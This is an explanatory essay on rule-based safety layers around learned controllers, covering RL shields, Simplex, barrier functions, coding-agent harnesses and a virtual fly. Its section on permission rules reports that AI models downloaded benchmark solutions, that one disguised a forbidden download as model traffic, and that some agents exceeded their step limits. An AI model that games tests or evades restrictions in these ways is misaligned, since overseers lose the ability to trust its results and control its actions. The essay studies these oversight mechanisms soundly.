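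Such a fault is easier to find in code than in a network's weights, but somebody has to look for it. The mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied rarely read evolved programs, which were often more than 1,000 lines long, and looked instead at the scores and at pictures of the results. Mathematicians can often do this safely, because they can check an arrangement of balls without understanding the program that found it. But a robot's control code is the product, and it will run in situations that nobody has tested.

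Short programs are easier to inspect. Guo and colleagues evolved a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. One rule fires the main engine if the craft is high up and falling faster than a set speed, and an engineer can change that speed directly. The program succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a neural network, but its average reward was lower (144 versus 214). These figures come from the best evolved program on a single simple task. The researchers suggest that engineers could formally verify such code, but they did not verify it.

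The fixed part underneath machine-written code can also be entirely learned. In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye et al., 2026), a language model writes code for a humanoid robot. At every step, the code outputs ten numbers that specify how the robot should walk, where its hands should go and how high its body should be. A frozen neural network turns these numbers into joint movements. The system keeps an edit to the code only if it raises the success rate. On a real robot, three rounds of improvement raised one program's success rate from 20% to 90%. Edits rarely replaced a program's basic plan, so in simulation the researchers restarted several times from new programs and kept the best result. RHO would instead have kept a varied frontier.

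Hand-written primitives are not always necessary. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a simulated robot and general numerical software, but no ready-made skills such as gripping. Each agent wrote and revised a single program instead of evolving a population, and that program then had to solve new problems without a language model. On 16 tasks, conventional planners with hand-written skills and symbols succeeded 47% of the time. The agents' programs averaged between 56% and 95%, depending on the model, and the two stronger models' programs also needed far less computing time than the planners. People still supplied the simulator, the description of each task and the test of success.

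Another task was to sort cubes into the right bins. The agents could not read the simulator's code, so they had to work out parts of the goal from rewards and images. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, wrote programs that assigned cubes to bins by the order in which the simulator listed them. This worked with four cubes but always failed with twenty. When the agents could read the code, their programs looked up each cube's target bin, and the average success rate rose from 43% to 95%. A test with only four cubes would have missed the mistake, but anyone who knew the intended goal could have found it by reading the original rule.

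## Rules that overrule a learned controller

A neural network that steers a robot has no hand-written control code that people can read to find faults. Engineers can instead put a shield between the network and the robot to block any action that could lead to a breach of a safety rule, much as permission rules can block a coding agent's commands.

Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A penalty for crashing, like a rule in a network's training loss, makes crashes less likely but does not rule them out, and the controller may have to crash many times before it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields that prevent unsafe actions during and after training, adapting an idea that Bloem and others had proposed in 2015 for ordinary control programs.

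An engineer writes a safety specification and a model of how the machine and its surroundings can change, and a program uses them to calculate which actions to block. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, including the rewards.

### A robot that must not run flat

Suppose the office's robot works along a corridor with its charger at one end. The Accounts tray is one step from the charger, the Complaints tray is two, and the front door, at the far end, is three. The battery holds 8 units and refills whenever the robot reaches the charger. A step normally uses 1 unit, but it uses 2 if a wheel slips. At each point, a learned controller chooses whether to move away from the charger or back toward it. The specification requires that the battery never run out before the robot reaches the charger.

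A state consists of a distance and a charge, so there are 24 states away from the charger. The program removes every state in which each available action might run the battery flat or lead to a state it has already removed. It repeats this until a pass removes nothing. The table shows the pass in which it removes each state:

| Distance from charger | Charge 1 | Charge 2 | Charge 3 | Charge 4 | Charge 5 | Charge 6 to 8 |
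|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | pass 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 steps | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 steps | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | pass 2 | pass 3 | safe |

The first pass keeps the state in which the robot is two steps from the charger with 3 units left in its battery, because a single step cannot empty the battery. But a step toward the charger might leave the robot one step away with 1 unit. The first pass removed that state, so the second pass removes the two-step state. The fourth pass removes nothing, and 15 safe states remain.

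The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is a safe state. The robot always reaches the Accounts tray from the charger with 6 or 7 units, so it may continue to Complaints, where it will have at least the 4 units it needs. Even if it has 6 units there, the most possible, going on to the door might leave it with 4. It would need 6 at the door to be sure of getting back, so the shield sends it home from Complaints.

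In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a learned controller operates the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit follows from the model of the tank and was not written in the specification. In the model, up to 2 litres a second can flow in for three seconds while nothing flows out, which would raise 94 litres to the forbidden 100. The calculation covered 602 states and took less than a second.

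Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield works with any controller, provided the model is correct. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if that action could make a violation unavoidable under the model.

### Filtering choices or correcting them

A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. When the robot reaches the Complaints tray, the list contains only "back". A post-shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

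Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that can work with a changing list of actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that can. Post-shields are easier to add and also work with a controller that has finished training.

However, a post-shield can complicate a controller's training. Suppose the controller chooses "out", the shield substitutes "back", and the robot earns a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing "out" or giving it the reward that "back" earned. Both options require the shield to stay in place after training, and under the second the controller never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. In their 2024 review of the field, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the machine actually carried out.

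The controller can also rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. It found the best route only when it ranked three actions and was not penalized for the ones the shield rejected.

Shields often speed up learning, because the controller spends no time on actions that end in a crash. In one simulation, a car with a shield learned faster than one without and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. But Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning, since a controller may need to explore widely to find the best strategy.

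### Accepting a small risk

The corridor shield never lets the robot reach the front door, although the round trip normally uses only 6 of its 8 units. It guards against a slip at every step as strictly as it guards against a single slip. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a less cautious shield that accounts for the probability of an accident.

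Suppose a wheel slips on 10% of steps, independently. From the Complaints tray, going to the door and then home takes four steps. With 6 units, the robot gets stranded only if at least three of them slip:

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

With 5 units, two slips are enough and the risk is 5.2%. With 4 units, one slip is enough and the risk is 34%. A shield that blocks any action with a risk above 1% therefore lets the robot go on to the door with 6 units and turns it back with fewer.

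Koenighofer and colleagues tested such limits on a simulated delivery drone that the wind sometimes blew off course. When the shield limited risk over the next 20 steps to 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a shield that allowed no risk. The zero-risk shield made the drone fly all the way around a building instead of between two buildings.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that adds probabilistic shields to standard training software in a few lines of Python. Its pre-shield allows only actions whose risk is within a set limit, or the least risky ones if none qualify. Users normally have to write the model themselves, which takes expertise, but the software generates it automatically for a family of simple grid worlds. In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery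 ground beside lava. Shields with limits of 1% and 0.1% prevented nearly all falls into the lava during training. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but kept falling in.

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. The office robot arrives at the Complaints tray with 6 units on 81% of its trips. If it always heads for the door then, its risk of getting stranded is 0.81 × 0.0037, or 0.3%, per trip. Over 500 trips, the chance that it gets stranded at least once is 78%, although each decision to head for the door had a risk below 1%.

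*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proved that this problem has no perfect solution. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. In each room it can either wait safely or do something that is certain to cause an accident, and the overall limit on accidents is 50%. A controller that causes an accident in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, stays within the limit. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable controller must therefore allow the dangerous action in both rooms. But then a controller that takes this action in both rooms will always cause an accident. The shield cannot tell these controllers apart because it observes only what the robot does in the room it enters.

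Heck and colleagues therefore give up some freedom for the controller in order to keep the guarantee. Their shields start by allowing only the safest actions. They then add choices that the controller has tried to make, one at a time, as long as the worst controller that the shield would allow stays within the overall limit. One version learns from stored records, and another learns while the machine runs. These are the results for a simulated drone whose controller ignored safety, with a 20% limit on crashes:

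| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| No risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed allowance of extra risk per action | 24.0% | 100% |
| New shield, built while running | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New shield, built from records | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield with a fixed allowance per action had no effect here, while the new shields stayed within the limit and allowed far more than the zero-risk shield. This benefit depends on the controller, since the new shields allowed no more than the zero-risk one when the drone chose its actions at random. The shield built while running was the slowest but handled at least 700 decisions a second.

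### Safe but unable to finish

A zero-risk shield for the corridor would allow trips to the door if the battery held 12 units. If engineers can show that no trip ever involves more than two slips, they could change the shield's assumptions to match, and 8 units would be enough for the six steps.

Even then, the robot might go back and forth between the charger and the Accounts tray forever. Koenighofer and colleagues explain why a shield cannot easily prevent this. The robot breaks a rule such as "never run flat" at a definite moment, but a requirement that it eventually reach the door, which researchers call a liveness property, has no such moment because the robot might still go there later. If the shield forces it to go now, it may be intervening unnecessarily. The shield can still block actions that would make the task impossible, such as draining the battery halfway to the door.

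*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps the task possible when one of the shield's assumptions is false. In one test, a controller operates a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could ignite the gas. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict, and the specification no longer determines what the shield should do.

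The system monitors whether its assumptions about the mine hold. When one fails, a program that learns logical rules weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and a second program checks whether any shield could still meet all the requirements. If none could, the first program weakens the requirements as well. In the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. People can read the new rule to see how the requirement changed.

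Georgescu and colleagues also required that high water always eventually clear. The check showed that no shield could ensure this, because methane might stay in the mine forever. They had to assume that the methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps in a row.

The controllers were trained while the original assumption held and tested when it did not. With a fixed shield that enforced both rules, they always failed the test. With the repairing shield they always passed, and their average reward was about the same (−765 versus −747). A purely rule-based controller built from the repaired specification also always passed but scored only −1,018, so the compliance came from the rules and the higher reward from learning.

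In a second test, a submarine in a video game used up oxygen faster than the rate assumed in the specification. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped only the goals that the submarine could no longer reach in time.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Shields correct individual actions, while the Simplex architecture can hand control of the whole machine to another controller. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers safely test and update new controllers on critical systems.

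A Simplex system has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor gives control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can keep it safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how the monitor can switch back once the machine is safe and stable.

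*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the same job as the learned controller. On a delivery drone, for example, it might only be able to land, which is much easier to verify than flying through a city. A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor substitute, because it would have the same design faults.

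The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used in F-16 fighters since 2014, works on a similar principle. It repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which that climb would clear the ground, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a turn over Arizona. Its record shows that a simple rule can take over a fast aircraft in time, but because the system overrules human pilots, that record can't be used to estimate how often a neural network flying the aircraft would need it.

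Recent versions use neural networks as the high-performance controller. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes one called Neural Simplex, and another in which each machine in a group has its own monitor. Switching too often interrupts the machine's work, so the safe controller in Neural Simplex passes some information to the learned one to reduce unnecessary switches. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which describes this cooperation, extends it to the systems that detect obstacles. *GURU* applies the pattern to teams of AI agents in engineering, using a rules engine to decide whether to accept an agent's proposal or fall back on a validated conventional program.

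### Control barrier functions

A table of states suits a corridor with three stops better than a machine whose position and speed vary continuously. For such machines, engineers often use a control barrier function, a formula h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. In a common version, every action must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

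where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as less of it remains, and at the edge it may not shrink at all.

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to αh, which is 2 metres a second at 4 metres and 0.5 metres a second at 1 metre. If the learned controller outputs a speed of 3 metres a second at 4 metres, the program reduces it to 2. The engineer must also make sure the robot can always slow down quickly enough to stay within this limit.

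*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses this method to make a robot meet deadlines, such as regular visits to a moving charger. The margin is the time left minus the longest time the robot might need. Suppose 60 steps remain, the charger is 20 metres away and can move 0.2 metres per step, and the robot is guaranteed to cover at least 1 metre per step. The charger could end up 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 metres away, so the robot might need 32 steps, and the margin is 60 − 32 = 28 steps. While the margin is large, the program leaves the learned controller's actions unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the program adds the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality.

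In simulations, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every period of 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56% of cases during training. When it also had to visit two randomly moving targets, it succeeded in 95.2%. The failures were mostly late arrivals, because the program relaxes the inequality when the robot cannot move fast enough. Yüksel and colleagues prove a limit on how late the robot can be. Their proof assumes a robot that can immediately move in any direction, so a car, which has to turn first, would need a different margin.

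### What can break a shield

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the office robot's battery wears out and a slip starts to drain 3 units, the robot may get stranded even though the shield works as designed. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a machine out of every state labelled "collision", but cannot ensure that the machine's vision system recognises an obstacle. Engineers can assume worse conditions than they expect, which makes the shield more cautious, or monitor the assumptions, as Georgescu and colleagues do. Other researchers have the shield learn its model from data, but its guarantees are weak until it has learned enough.

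A machine may also be unable to tell which state it is in. If two corridors look identical, the shield must track both possibilities and allow only actions that are safe in both. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of places that look alike. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps this manageable by building the shield from smaller connected shields, each tracking a limited number of possibilities.

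Delay has a similar effect, because the shield works from where the machine was a moment ago. A car at 20 metres a second covers 4 metres in a fifth of a second, so a shield whose readings are that old must brake at least 4 metres earlier. In 2023 Filip Cano and colleagues calculated shields that allow for the longest possible delay in the input signals, and tested them in a driving simulator.

Realistic models can also have too many states. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, partly by leaving out features that do not affect safety, but real applications may need far more. TempestPy has to list every state individually, so it can handle only small models. Another approach is to look only a few steps ahead from the machine's current state while it runs.

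A car's position alone doesn't determine whether it is safe, because a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but will crash if it is moving fast. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) calculate shields that also limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The straightforward way to check jerk is to store four successive positions, but they show that three are enough and that fewer are not always enough. On a road with 100 possible positions, this reduces the number of sequences from 100 million to 1 million. Their program can also discard every sequence that breaks the speed limit before it checks acceleration, so it never has to examine most of the unsafe sequences.

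## The hand-written program around a language-model agent

A language model only outputs text. For it to fix a bug, other software has to send it the code, apply its edits and return the results. Engineers call this software a harness or a scaffold, and the model and harness together are an agent. Like a shield, a harness can block an action, but it also runs everything else around the model.

### One request, step by step

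Suppose the office's sorting program puts final notices in Accounts instead of Urgent, and a clerk asks a coding agent to fix it. The harness runs a loop:

1. Build the context, which is the text the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the clerk's request and a record of the work so far.
2. Send the context to the model. The model replies with a request to read the file of sorting rules.
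3. Parse the reply. The harness checks that the request names an existing tool and includes the details the tool needs, such as a file name.
4. Check permission. The harness's rules allow the agent to read files in the project folder.
5. Run the tool, which opens the file.
6. Add the file's text to the context and return to step 2.

On the second pass, the model works out that the program always fires the first matching rule, so the rule for ordinary bills fires before the rule for final notices. The model asks to change their order. Edits need approval, so the harness asks the clerk, who agrees. On the third pass, the model asks to run the program's tests, and on the fourth it writes that the problem is fixed. This reply contains no tool request, so the loop ends. 0xlumos, in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, describes the same stopping rule in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose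 loop repeats if the reply contains a tool request and no other stopping condition applies.

| Fixed rules determine | The model determines |
|---|---|
| what goes into the context | which file to read |
| which tools exist and how to request them | what is wrong with the program |
| which requests need approval | what to change |
| the maximum number of steps | when to stop, within that limit |

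*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that the division is not always this clear. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a language model can review requests for approval alongside the written rules. Some users also run a second loop around the first. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes harnesses that check, after the model stops, whether the task is finished, and restart the work if it isn't.

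The eleven harnesses vary widely in size. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. It gives the model one tool, a shell that runs typed commands, while Claude Code has 43. Mini-SWE-agent's only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. All eleven look for code with exact methods such as text search, and none uses a learned measure of similarity.

### Marcus on Claude Code

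On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. A routine update included a debugging file that led to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*.

In April the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak vindicated his long-held case for neurosymbolic AI. He describes a file called print.ts as Claude Code's kernel, with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Much of it is a large if–then conditional inside a deterministic loop, which he says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized. He thinks Anthropic wrote it this way because language models are too erratic to handle patterns that must be matched exactly. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

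The program's main loop, which calls the model and runs its tools, is in query.ts, not print.ts. Query.ts has 1,729 lines, according to *Claude Code Exposed* (2026). Print.ts belongs to the non-interactive mode, which lets scripts and other programs run Claude Code. Users select this mode with the option "--print", according to Anthropic's documentation. The 3,167 lines are a single function in print.ts, according to the software studio NineTwoThree. The function runs the session and handles matters such as interruptions and usage limits.

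This mistake doesn't settle the argument, because query.ts is also an explicit loop with conditions. The quality of the code, which Marcus himself calls "a mess", doesn't settle it either. People may not have written much of the code by hand, since NineTwoThree notes that the share of code Anthropic attributed to AI had reached 100% by the time of the leak. If so, it resembles the evolved robot programs, which weren't written by hand either.

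Critics replied that a harness is ordinary software and the model does the reasoning. Almost every program contains loops and if–then conditions, so by Marcus's standard a website that checks a password before opening a chatbot would also be neurosymbolic. Some of the leaked rules don't affect the agent's work. According to Scientific American, one checks for phrases that suggest a frustrated user, but only so that Anthropic can track how often this happens.

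I think the critics are right about most of the code. MYCIN's rules contained medical knowledge, and changing one could change a diagnosis, whereas the conditions in a harness contain nothing about why the sorting program misfiles final notices. But some of these conditions constrain the model, for example by rejecting a malformed request or blocking a command, and that is enough to count as "neurosymbolic" under the broad definition.

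Marcus's claim that the harness explains Claude Code's strength is easier to test than the label. If he is right, the same model should do much worse in a simpler harness.

### The same model in different harnesses

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks from real software projects. Hidden tests determined whether each solution worked. One harness was mini-SWE-agent, and the other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

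| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They then calculated that the task explains 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. They attribute the remaining 65% to variation between runs on the same task. But each combination of model and harness had only one counted attempt per task, so this share also includes any tendency of a model or harness to suit particular tasks.

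The 0.3% figure understates how much the harness mattered. Averaged over the three models, the three harnesses' success rates were 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of these averages is about 0.00016, and the variance of all the outcomes is about 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056. The ratio of the two is 0.3%. Yet Pi failed on 7.8% of tasks and OpenCode on 4.8%, so Pi failed over one and a half times as often. Most of this difference comes from Inkling, the weakest model. The other two models solved almost every task, so a harness could do little to improve their results.

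The model's 2.7% is also specific to this experiment, because including a much weaker model among the three would have raised it.

### Comparing a swap with a rerun

An agent can fail a task on Monday and solve it on Tuesday with nothing changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of simply running the same one again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks. These are some of the results on its 45 hardest tasks, with the number solved in each run:

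| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

They also counted flips, tasks that an agent solves in one run but not in the other. If an agent solves three tasks only in the first run and three others only in the second, six of the 45 tasks have flipped, or 13%, but the total score stays the same. The median flip rate was 13% for both a rerun and a change of harness, and 26% for a change of model.

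These results count against Marcus's explanation. With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own model, Claude Code did no better than the 100-line mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code solved 95.1% and mini-SWE-agent solved 93.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5 also solved about as many of the 45 hardest tasks with a year-old release of Claude Code as with a recent one.

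Similarly, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team recalled on Hacker News (as bcherny) that Sonnet 3.5 could work unattended for less than 30 seconds when Claude Code came out, while Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. The harness changed over that period too, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time. A set of 445 tasks can usually detect a difference of about 5 points, and in eight of the twelve comparisons on that set, the harnesses differed by no more than that.

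One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse on the larger set in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is how the harnesses handle replies that reach the maximum length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended when a reply reached the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although this could be chance (p = 0.076).

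With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A company that chose a harness based on one such result could easily lose the advantage when it switched models.

### Older models needed more help

Harness design mattered more in 2024. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits SWE-agent, the predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, with the first experimental evidence that a better interface could substantially raise a fixed model's score. In one SWE-agent test, a model solved 18% of tasks when the harness showed it 100 lines of a file at a time, and 12.7% when it showed the whole file. Newer models seem to need less of this help, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict.

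Some recent studies still report large gaps between harnesses. Liu and Han cite one in which the scores of five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Much of the gap may come from how well the researchers connected each harness to the benchmark.

### The shortest possible harness

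These experiments measure what another half a million lines of code add to a harness of a hundred lines. None of them tests a model without a harness. Such a model cannot open a file, so it would fail nearly every task unless a person copied text back and forth.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, came closest to removing the harness. They wrote a bare loop with no standing instructions and a single working tool, a shell. Its description was 240 tokens long, compared with 12,800 for Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions. Across five models and 100 tasks, the bare loop solved about as many tasks as Claude Code and Codex, and slightly more with some models.

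Marcus makes a better argument than the one about print.ts when he points out that a model running code hands an important part of the work to a symbolic system. The shell lets an agent use compilers and tests, which follow exact rules. Every harness in these comparisons normally provides a shell, so comparing harnesses cannot measure how much those programs contribute.

Dan and colleagues found that agents which ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. This correlation may not be causal, since an agent may be more likely to run tests when it is close to a solution. Liu and Han found that removing the shell from Claude Code changed Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest tasks by at most one task. A strong model may therefore often write correct code without running it, but 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss from removing the shell.

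### What each turn costs

Harnesses differ more clearly in cost than in scores. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the whole context each time. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the cost still adds up. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, rereading 100,000 tokens costs 2.2 cents, as much as writing 1,000 new ones. With a context that long, every call adds this charge, even one that only looks up a file name.

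The largest reported difference between harnesses comes from Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that one harness, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose, though success rates differed by at most 8 points.

I doubt the real difference was so large. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figures work out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a harness that sends instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far with every call. Vats and Golev took the totals from the harnesses, and acknowledge that differences in how the harnesses count tokens may contribute to the gap.

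Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its token counts and the model's list prices. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code.

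Higher token use does not always come from longer instructions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions but used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

### Instructions and permission rules

Two harnesses can get the same benchmark score even if one asks before deleting a file and the other doesn't. Benchmarks usually run in disposable copies of a project, where a deleted file harms nobody. They also don't measure whether the harness records the agent's actions so people can review them later.

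*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that, by default, Claude Code can read files in its starting folder but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the leaked source code, the harness follows any written rule that allows or denies a request. If no rule does, it asks for approval and treats an error while asking as a refusal.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes several ways to restrict the agent:

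- An instruction in a project file, such as "never delete letters", is a preference that the model may fail to follow.
- A permission rule makes the harness refuse or ask, whatever the model outputs.
- A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach.
- A managed policy contains settings that an organization imposes and users cannot turn off.

A permission rule usually checks the request, not its consequences. If the office allows its agent to run the tests without asking, the agent can also run anything it has written into the test file. A sandbox would still keep that code away from files outside the project. This guarantee is weaker than a shield's, because nobody has modeled what each command could lead to.

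*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares enforcing rules on agents with only instructing agents to follow them. In eight runs, a program enforced limits on the agents, including how many steps they could take and which files they could edit. In three others, Claude Code agents received their rules only as instructions. These agents often exceeded their limit of 30 steps, and one reached 67. Three runs are too few to show how often this would happen elsewhere, but they do show that instructions alone don't guarantee that agents stay within a limit.

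People who run benchmarks have also learned to enforce rules with code instead of relying on instructions. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked all network connections except the one to the model. Dan and colleagues did the same, and their block stopped a forbidden download that Gemini had disguised as traffic to the model. They also replaced an instruction not to edit the tests with a program that restores the test files before grading.

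Hand-written restrictions can contain mistakes too. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.74 of Claude Code list a fix for a bug that let a user's rule allowing an action override a managed policy that required the agent to ask for permission. Both rules were explicit, and the fault was in the code that decided which one took priority.

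## Brain emulations with hand-written parts

An emulated brain needs other software to do anything, much as a language model needs a harness to open a file. A living brain receives signals from the eyes, skin and other organs, and it moves muscles that change what those organs sense next. Researchers who emulate only the brain therefore have to supply senses, a body and a world, as well as a substitute for any part of the nervous system they have not mapped.

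In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary can imitate the writing style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

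### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the loop behind it:

1. A program turns events in the virtual world into activity in chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
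2. A model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the contacts between neurons, runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons. Two types, called DNa01 and DNa02, control steering. Others control forward speed, grooming and feeding.
4. Controllers turn these signals into joint movements, and a physics program simulates the body for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

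The brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, treats every neuron alike. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises with incoming signals and leaks back toward rest. If it passes −45, the neuron fires and sends a signal to its targets. The signal's strength at each target is proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons. With the published settings, one signal through 100 synapses raises a resting target's voltage by at most 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 needed to make it fire. Two such signals arriving together would raise it by 8.7, so the target fires.

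Eon's fly combines measured, learned and hand-chosen parts:

| Part | Origin | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between neurons | Measured | Electron microscope images of a female fly's brain, from the project FlyWire |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets | Learned | A trained program's predictions from the images |
| Response of each neuron | Chosen by hand | One simple equation, with most values from earlier work |
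| Visual system | Measured and learned | A second model, with measured wiring and trained settings |
| Shape of the body | Measured | NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan |
| Walking | Learned | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links from the senses to the brain and from the brain to the body | Chosen by hand | Guided by experiments on real flies |

Shiu and colleagues set the strength of a single synapse so that sugar would activate a feeding neuron. The response to sugar in Eon's fly is therefore weak evidence that the wiring alone produces feeding, although their model still worked when they changed this strength by 30%.

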